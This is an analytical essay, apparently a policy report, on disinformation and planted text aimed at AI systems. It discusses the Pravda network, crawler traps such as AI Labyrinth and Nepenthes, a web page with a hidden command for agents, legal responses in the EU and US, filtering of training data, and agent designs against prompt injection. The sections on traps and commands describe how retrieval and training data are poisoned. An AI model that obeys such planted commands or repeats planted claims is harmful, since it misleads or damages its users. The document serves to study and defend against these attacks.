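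A lobbyist could give the same reasons, except for the wish to be remembered. Cowen has an interest in disclosure because of that wish, since a model can imitate him only if it connects his ideas with his name. Piro's client has no such interest, because an argument for Israel usually persuades more people if they don't know that Israel paid for it.

*Writing For The AIs*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes three aims: passing on knowledge, arguing for one's beliefs in the hope that AI systems will adopt them, and supplying enough text for a later simulation of oneself. Alexander says writing for AIs leaves him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out". Still, it can have an effect, since GPT has sometimes answered his questions by referring him to his own old posts. Even honest writers can't ensure that a model will credit them. It may absorb one of Cowen's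 arguments in training and repeat it as its own view.

Fact-checkers have a more practical reason to write for AI systems. Their corrections can fill data voids, such as the one around the supposed F-16 instructor Jepp Hansen. Many fact-checkers also add ClaimReview to their articles, a set of labels in the page's code that lets software identify the claim examined and the article's conclusion. Human visitors don't see these labels, but the labels repeat what the visible article says.

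Filling voids is slower and more expensive than creating them. Dougan's operation paid about 50 cents per article, whereas a reporter has to phone somebody in Velnitsa to find out who controls the town. The Cipher Brief argues that AI companies have little commercial reason to help, because most of their customers don't see manipulation confined to obscure subjects. A correction can also make a false claim more prominent, as Germain thinks his BBC article about hot dogs did. Fact-checkers can reduce that risk by putting the true statement in the headline, so a search tool that retrieves only the title still gets the right answer.

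### Crawler traps and wartime deception

Some site owners write instructions for machines asking crawlers to stay out, but these requests don't always work. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that chatbots retrieved information from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. The developers of three of the eight chatbots hadn't made their crawlers' names public, so publishers couldn't block those crawlers by name.

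In March 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, introduced a tool called AI Labyrinth. When the tool detects a crawler that ignores a site owner's wishes, it adds links that human visitors can't see. The links lead to AI-generated pages with more links, and the crawler wastes time and computing power on them. Anything that follows several such links is almost certainly a program, which helps Cloudflare recognize it later. Cloudflare fills the pages with real scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site, because it doesn't want to add to misinformation on the web.

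Other traps are designed with less care. The free program Nepenthes can fill its pages with meaningless text to try to damage models that train on it. A site owner has a fair complaint against a company whose crawler ignored a clear request not to crawl, but any damage would hurt the model's users, who did nothing wrong. The risk from gibberish is probably small where developers rewrite pages before training. Plausible false statements would be more likely to survive that rewriting, so Cloudflare was right to avoid them.

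States at war may also want to mislead an opponent's machines. The Cipher Brief cites Ukraine's "AI-enabled counter-operations", along with the leaked Russian plans, as signs that influence campaigns are moving from social media to the sources AI systems use. The quoted phrase could refer to accurate corrections of Russian claims or to new falsehoods, and the two should be judged differently.

Suppose Ukraine published a false report that a bridge had collapsed, hoping that AI agents planning Russian supply routes would read it. Many people would accept this as an ordinary ruse, since armies have long tried to deceive each other. But any crawler can read a page on the open web, so a chatbot might repeat the report to a family deciding how to leave the area. Ukraine couldn't prevent this without also warning the Russians.

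### Source selection by AI companies

AI answers can be slanted even when nobody plants anything. Klonick and DiResta argue that the debate has focused on what foreign actors and mass-produced AI text add to the web, and has neglected how AI companies decide what to retrieve, which sources are accessible, and which data only certain companies can use.

Suppose Velnitsa has a good local newspaper that charges for access, and one AI company buys a license to it while another doesn't. The second company's chatbot has to rely on free pages, such as the website of one army's press office. The two chatbots could then give different accounts of the same battle, even if every page they used was accurate. Their users wouldn't know that the accounts differed because only one company had licensed the newspaper.

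Copilot links to the Pravda network much more often than its rivals do, which supports the argument. But any search tool has to choose a few pages from billions, so selection by itself isn't wrong. Klonick and DiResta's stronger point is that users can't see these choices, so they can't allow for them as they might for a newspaper's known politics.

### Which feature carries the objection

The table compares these cases with the Pravda network and the heater page that contains a hidden command. Its example for Ukraine is the invented bridge report.

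| Case | True or false | Disclosed or covert | Visible to people | Claim or command | Single or mass-produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Often false | Covert | Yes | Claims | Millions of copied articles |
| Hanover Institute | Largely sourced, but selective | Disclosed at the foot of the page | Yes | Claims | More than 100 different reports |
| Cowen's columns | Opinions he holds | Signed | Yes | Claims | Single |
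| Fact-check with ClaimReview | True, if the check is sound | Signed | Article yes, labels no | Claims | Single |
| AI Labyrinth | True but irrelevant | Publicly announced, with disguised pages | No | Claims | Mass-produced |
| False bridge report | False | Covert | Yes | Claim | Single |
| Heater page with a hidden command | Accurate description | Covert | Description yes, command no | Command | Single |
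| Source selection | No planted text | Mostly undisclosed | No | Neither | Neither |

Cowen and the fact-checkers also write for machines, so that alone can't be what makes a case objectionable. Hiding text from human visitors isn't enough either, because ClaimReview labels mislead nobody. Even commands can be harmless, as in a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what to do. A site's owner is entitled to set rules for the site, whereas the heater company has no right to direct the parent's chatbot. Volume matters mainly when it makes one source look like many, so a weather service that generates a page for every village in a country does nothing wrong.

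Falsehood is a better candidate, but it doesn't cover the heater page, whose description is accurate, or any Hanover report that is accurate but one-sided. In these cases, as with the Pravda network, the publisher knowingly leaves end readers with a wrong idea of the facts or of who is vouching for them. The canceled truck remains an exception, because it harmed people whom nobody had misled.

On this test, Hanover is less objectionable than the Pravda network but still at fault. Unlike the Pravda sites, it names its sponsor to anyone who opens the page. But Piro wrote for readers who mostly wouldn't open the page, and it put the sponsor's name where a chatbot was likely to leave it out. AI companies share the responsibility, since three of the five chatbots in Drop Site's test did pass the information on.

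Some people would still object even if every answer named the sponsor, because few of Israel's critics could spend a million dollars on replies. That objection applies to all paid advocacy, but it is stronger here because a chatbot can give a one-word answer that reflects only the best-funded view, while a list of search results may show opposing views side by side.

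## What each label means for law and countermeasures

The label officials give to text written for AI systems largely determines who can act against it and what they have to prove. A campaign can fit more than one label, so several authorities may be able to act at once.

| Treated as | Who can act | What they mainly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign propaganda | Foreign ministries, sanctions authorities, media regulators | Who runs the campaign, and that it serves a foreign power |
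| Manipulation of users | Consumer and platform regulators, search companies | That a seller misled customers, or that an AI company neglected a risk to its users |
| A security attack | Security teams, police, prosecutors | What the text did, or was meant to do, to a system; for a criminal charge, usually unauthorized access or damage |

### Foreign interference and sanctions

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses the category foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which doesn't depend on whether a text is false. The EEAS's *The threat landscape* defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that could harm values, procedures or political processes. A state, a non-state group or a proxy can be behind it. Proxies include groups that someone covertly finances and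 controls, according to an early version of the definition (EEAS, 2021).

This category fits web flooding better than most definitions of propaganda do, because an analyst doesn't have to identify a human audience or check every article. Publishing the same material under nearly a hundred site names is manipulative even when a particular article is accurate. But the category excludes the heater company and any political party that floods the web in its own country, since neither is foreign.

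EU DisinfoLab (2023), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, points out that existing law offers few ways to counter conduct that is "mostly non-illegal", which puts pressure on lawmakers to write new rules.

For now, the EU mostly relies on sanctions. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) sanctions Yevgeny Shevchenko. His company runs "Portal Kombat" (VIGINUM's name for the Pravda network), which spreads pro-Russian content and targets several Western countries. The Council's one-paragraph justification doesn't mention chatbots or identify any false article, so the Council didn't have to settle whether he was writing for AI systems. The sanctions freeze any assets he has in the EU and bar him from entering, which may have little effect on a web developer in Crimea.

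The EU's July 2023 sanctions on the Social Design Agency didn't stop the company either. The leaked plan with monthly targets for AI platforms dates from January 2026. In November 2026 the EU also sanctioned 24 of the company's employees, according to The Insider. Sanctions on individuals may deter people who hope to travel or work in Europe, which sanctions on the company alone could not do.

A separate EU ban on broadcasting RT and other listed Russian outlets could affect chatbots directly, because it also covers companies that help distribute the content. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026, last updated 17 July) interprets "broadcast" as distributing any kind of content by any means, and says that search engines are covered. Following a ruling by the EU's highest court, it also applies the ban to anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for making the content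 available to the public, even if they earn nothing from it.

The Commission doesn't mention chatbots there, although Maristany de las Casas had asked it in October 2025 to clarify how the sanctions apply to their answers. A chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine, so an answer that reproduces an RT article probably falls under the ban. But the Commission allows extracts that objectively show people what the banned outlets are saying. Claude's cautious answer about the village of Volnoye, which named the source of the claim, comes close to that, but an answer that states the claim as fact does not.

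In April 2026 the EU extended the ban to sites that mirror banned outlets, as the EEAS announced. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2026), a site counts as a mirror if it meets at least two of five criteria:

- substantially identical content
- the same branding, design or interface
- overlapping ownership, control or management
- users redirected or moved from the banned outlet
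- the same technical infrastructure, such as code or domains

The Pravda sites would have trouble meeting two of these criteria as mirrors of RT because, although they copy some of RT's articles, they have their own design, owner and code, and much of their material comes from Telegram. But if the Council banned one Pravda site by name, the others would easily qualify as mirrors of it. Republishing RT word for word already breached the ban, according to RUSI's *Defending Democracy*, so the new rule matters mainly for a site's other content.

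Enforcement is weak even in simple cases. ISD found that banned outlets were still largely accessible in EU countries three years after the first restrictions. For Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*, researchers reported to X 125 posts that clearly shared banned content, citing the regulation each time, and found a pattern of inaction. A chatbot that paraphrases the same content without a link would be harder to catch.

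The United States relies more on disclosure. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people in the country who do political or publicity work for a foreign government to register with the Department of Justice, file copies of what they distribute and label it conspicuously. The filing duty covers material meant to circulate "among two or more persons". A publisher who expects chatbots to pass a page's content on to people could not easily avoid this duty by arguing that the page was written only for crawlers.

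The act doesn't forbid advocacy, and it can't force Shevchenko to register from Crimea. Its labels were also designed for readers who see the whole document, so a chatbot can easily leave out Piro's notice on the Hanover Institute's reports. The government could require registered agents to name the sponsor in every section of a web page, or in a standard field that software can read.

### Rules that protect users

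Consumer law fits the heater and Apollo-9 cases better because both involve a seller and a customer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from hiding important information or posting fake reviews. China's advertising and competition laws also prohibit false claims about products. CCTV presented "AI poisoning" as a consumer problem when it staged the Apollo-9 demonstration in March 2026. A regulator using these laws would have to show that the reviews were invented, but wouldn't have to decide whether anyone can deceive a chatbot. The laws don't cover a false report about a war, because nobody is selling anything.

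Google can act against both. Its spam rules for Search now prohibit attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses", and it began enforcing them through an update in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Google doesn't have to prove who is behind a page or take anyone to court, and it can act while a campaign is still running. But it hasn't explained how it will detect violations. Site owners also can't reliably see whether AI answers use their pages, so a business might not know that it had lost its place in those answers, or why. The rules cover only Google's own products.

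The EU's Digital Services Act places the main duty on the AI company. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has about 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. By January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce its service's risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. An outside auditor will check its compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

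These duties don't depend on the publisher's intent. OpenAI has to consider the risk of false answers in a data void whether a propagandist or an honest but mistaken reporter filled it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They also think it may have to cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. If they are right, the law would cover false claims that a model learned in training as well as those it retrieved.

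The act also lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study such risks. They could use the data to find out how often ordinary users see answers based on propaganda. But ChatGPT is the first chatbot with this designation, and one wrong answer about Velnitsa would hardly be a risk on the scale the law addresses.

The EU's AI Act is less relevant to planted text than it seems. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The prohibition applies to people who supply or use an AI system that purposefully manipulates others. The Velnitsa publisher supplies only a web page, and the developer of a chatbot that repeats the report did not intend to deceive anyone. The prohibition would apply more clearly to someone who built a chatbot to spread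 the story.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. The delay makes little difference to disinformation written for AI systems, because those rules cover uses such as recruitment, credit and border control. The act's duty to publish a summary of a model's training data already applies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it. A reader can learn from such a summary that a developer used Common Crawl, but not whether a particular false article got past the filters.

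### Why publishing a page is seldom a computer crime

Computer-misuse laws mostly punish people for getting into systems they aren't allowed to use. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the ban on exceeding authorized access narrowly. A police sergeant had looked up a license plate in exchange for money, but he was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose didn't make the search a crime under this law.

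The Velnitsa publisher has an even simpler defense, because he used only his own website and the crawler accessed it. A person who plants a comment on Reddit uses someone else's computer, but through an account that anyone can open. Breaking the site's rules about promotion probably isn't enough to make that access unauthorized.

Some offenses don't require access. The same American law punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Damage includes impairing the integrity of information. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorized acts meant to impair a program or make data unreliable. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. The English High Court held that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to messages sent only to disrupt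 its system.

A prosecutor could argue that an AI company agrees to collect web pages but not to receive hidden commands. This argument is strongest for an injected instruction that makes an agent delete files or forward private email, since the harm resembles an ordinary computer crime. It is much weaker for a false claim, because the crawler copies the page correctly, the model processes it like any other page, and a court would have to decide that a wrong answer counts as damage to a computer.

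Stretching these laws to cover false claims would also be dangerous. A broad law against attacks on a system's integrity could criminalize journalists whose accurate reports led a government's chatbot to stop denying a massacre. Any new offense should therefore cover only narrower conduct, such as hiding commands from the user.

The security label is still useful when no one can be prosecuted. After the canceled delivery, the relief organization can treat the false report as a security incident without knowing who published it. It can save a copy of the page, warn other organizations that use similar agents, and require a dispatcher to approve cancellations.

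### Filtering the training data

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered propaganda out of the training data for a model that covers 34 European languages. The developers used lists of banned web addresses, including sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, but still found strongly anti-Western material and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, and removed every group whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Their stated reason was that Russian state media pollute the web, and through it language models, with falsehoods.

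A topic filter avoids having to judge each article, but it can't separate propaganda from reporting on the same topic. The same groups could contain an exiled journalist's investigation of the Bucha massacre, a historian's work on Stalin's purges or health advice for gay readers. Losing these may be acceptable in a model meant mainly to write good Latvian or Estonian. It would be more serious in a chatbot that answers Russian speakers' questions about the war, because the model would have learned less about the subject where Russian propaganda is most active.

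The topic filter covered only Russian-language text. A Pravda article in German or Polish would be removed only if its address was on a blocklist or another filter caught it, and the network keeps adding new addresses. Filtering the training data also does not remove pages that a chatbot looks up later.

Developers can also block sites during a search, but the Global Disinformation Index found no measurable drop in Claude's agreement with false claims when it tried this. Blocklists can miss reposted articles. In an example from Maristany de las Casas, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. It had found the article on an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it, so a blocklist containing only RT's own addresses would not have helped.

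Maristany de las Casas suggests that AI companies maintain a shared list of state-linked sources and block or label the sources on it. Agreeing on the list would be hard. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, for example, counted Al Jazeera as state-aligned propaganda, and blocking it on that basis would remove one of the main sources of reporting on the Middle East. Any mistake in a shared list would also affect every chatbot that used it. Labeling is safer when experts disagree about a source, because readers can still see what it reported.

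### Separating commands and labeling sources

Injected instructions call for a different remedy, since a blocklist can't include every page that might contain one. A developer can divide the work between two models. The first reads the web page and can only fill in a form with fixed choices, such as whether the road to Velnitsa is open, closed or unknown. The second can send email or cancel deliveries but sees only the completed form. If the page contains a command to forward the user's files, the command may fool the first model, but that model can't carry it out or pass it on.

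The design limits what a command can do, but it doesn't make the first model better at judging claims. A false report or a hidden command can still make that model choose "closed". The design also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that can receive only fixed choices can't follow a page of installation notes, even when the user wants it to.

Labels can help when readers would doubt a claim if they knew its source, as with the sanctioned foundation's stories in the Demos test. The EU publishes the names of the organizations it sanctions, so a search tool could match them to their websites and attach a notice to any passage from those sites before passing it to the model. The chatbot's software could then show the notice beside the answer, so readers would see it even if the answer itself left it out.

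The AI Act requires a different kind of label. Since August 2026, developers have had to make their systems mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. The mark could help a crawler recognize machine-written articles, but it doesn't show who ordered them or whether they are true. Honest publishers use AI too, and a propagandist can choose software that leaves no mark. Many of the Pravda network's articles would lack one because people wrote the original posts.

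For web flooding, it would be more useful to tell the reader when all the sources have the same origin. The software could compare the retrieved pages, group those that share long passages or the same unusual details, and look for the earliest version. If five pages about Velnitsa all derive from one Telegram post, the answer could read, "Five sites report this, but all appear to repeat one post."

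This notice doesn't require a blocklist or a decision about whether the claim is true. It would also be accurate for forty newspapers that carried the same news agency story. Copies that AI has reworded are harder to group. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, warns that AI can reword a message in many ways without changing its meaning, which weakens any method based on exact duplication. Software that groups pages by meaning would catch more of these copies, but it would sometimes mistake independent accounts of the same event for copies. Telling readers that several witnesses are one source would be a serious error, so the notice should appear only when the evidence of copying is strong.

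### The cost of exaggeration

Responding to a campaign can do harm even when analysts have identified it correctly. Scala recommends judging separately how confident analysts are that manipulation is taking place and how much damage it could do. A grave threat may justify close monitoring even if the evidence is weak, while a minor one may need only a record even if the evidence is strong. He also warns against treating legitimate dissent as a threat, and recommends checking afterwards whether the response spread the message further. His paper proposes an exercise for testing this approach but doesn't report any results.

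By these criteria, the Pravda network warrants steady documentation more than alarm. One operation almost certainly runs the sites, but Maristany de las Casas found hardly any links to them in chatbot answers. The danger could be greater in a language with few speakers or during a local election, where the sites compete with fewer reliable sources.

The operator can also show a funder headlines about corrupted chatbots, and exaggeration can lead people to distrust accurate answers. Researchers can reduce both risks by reporting how often a false claim appears in answers to neutral questions, separately from the results for questions designed to elicit it.
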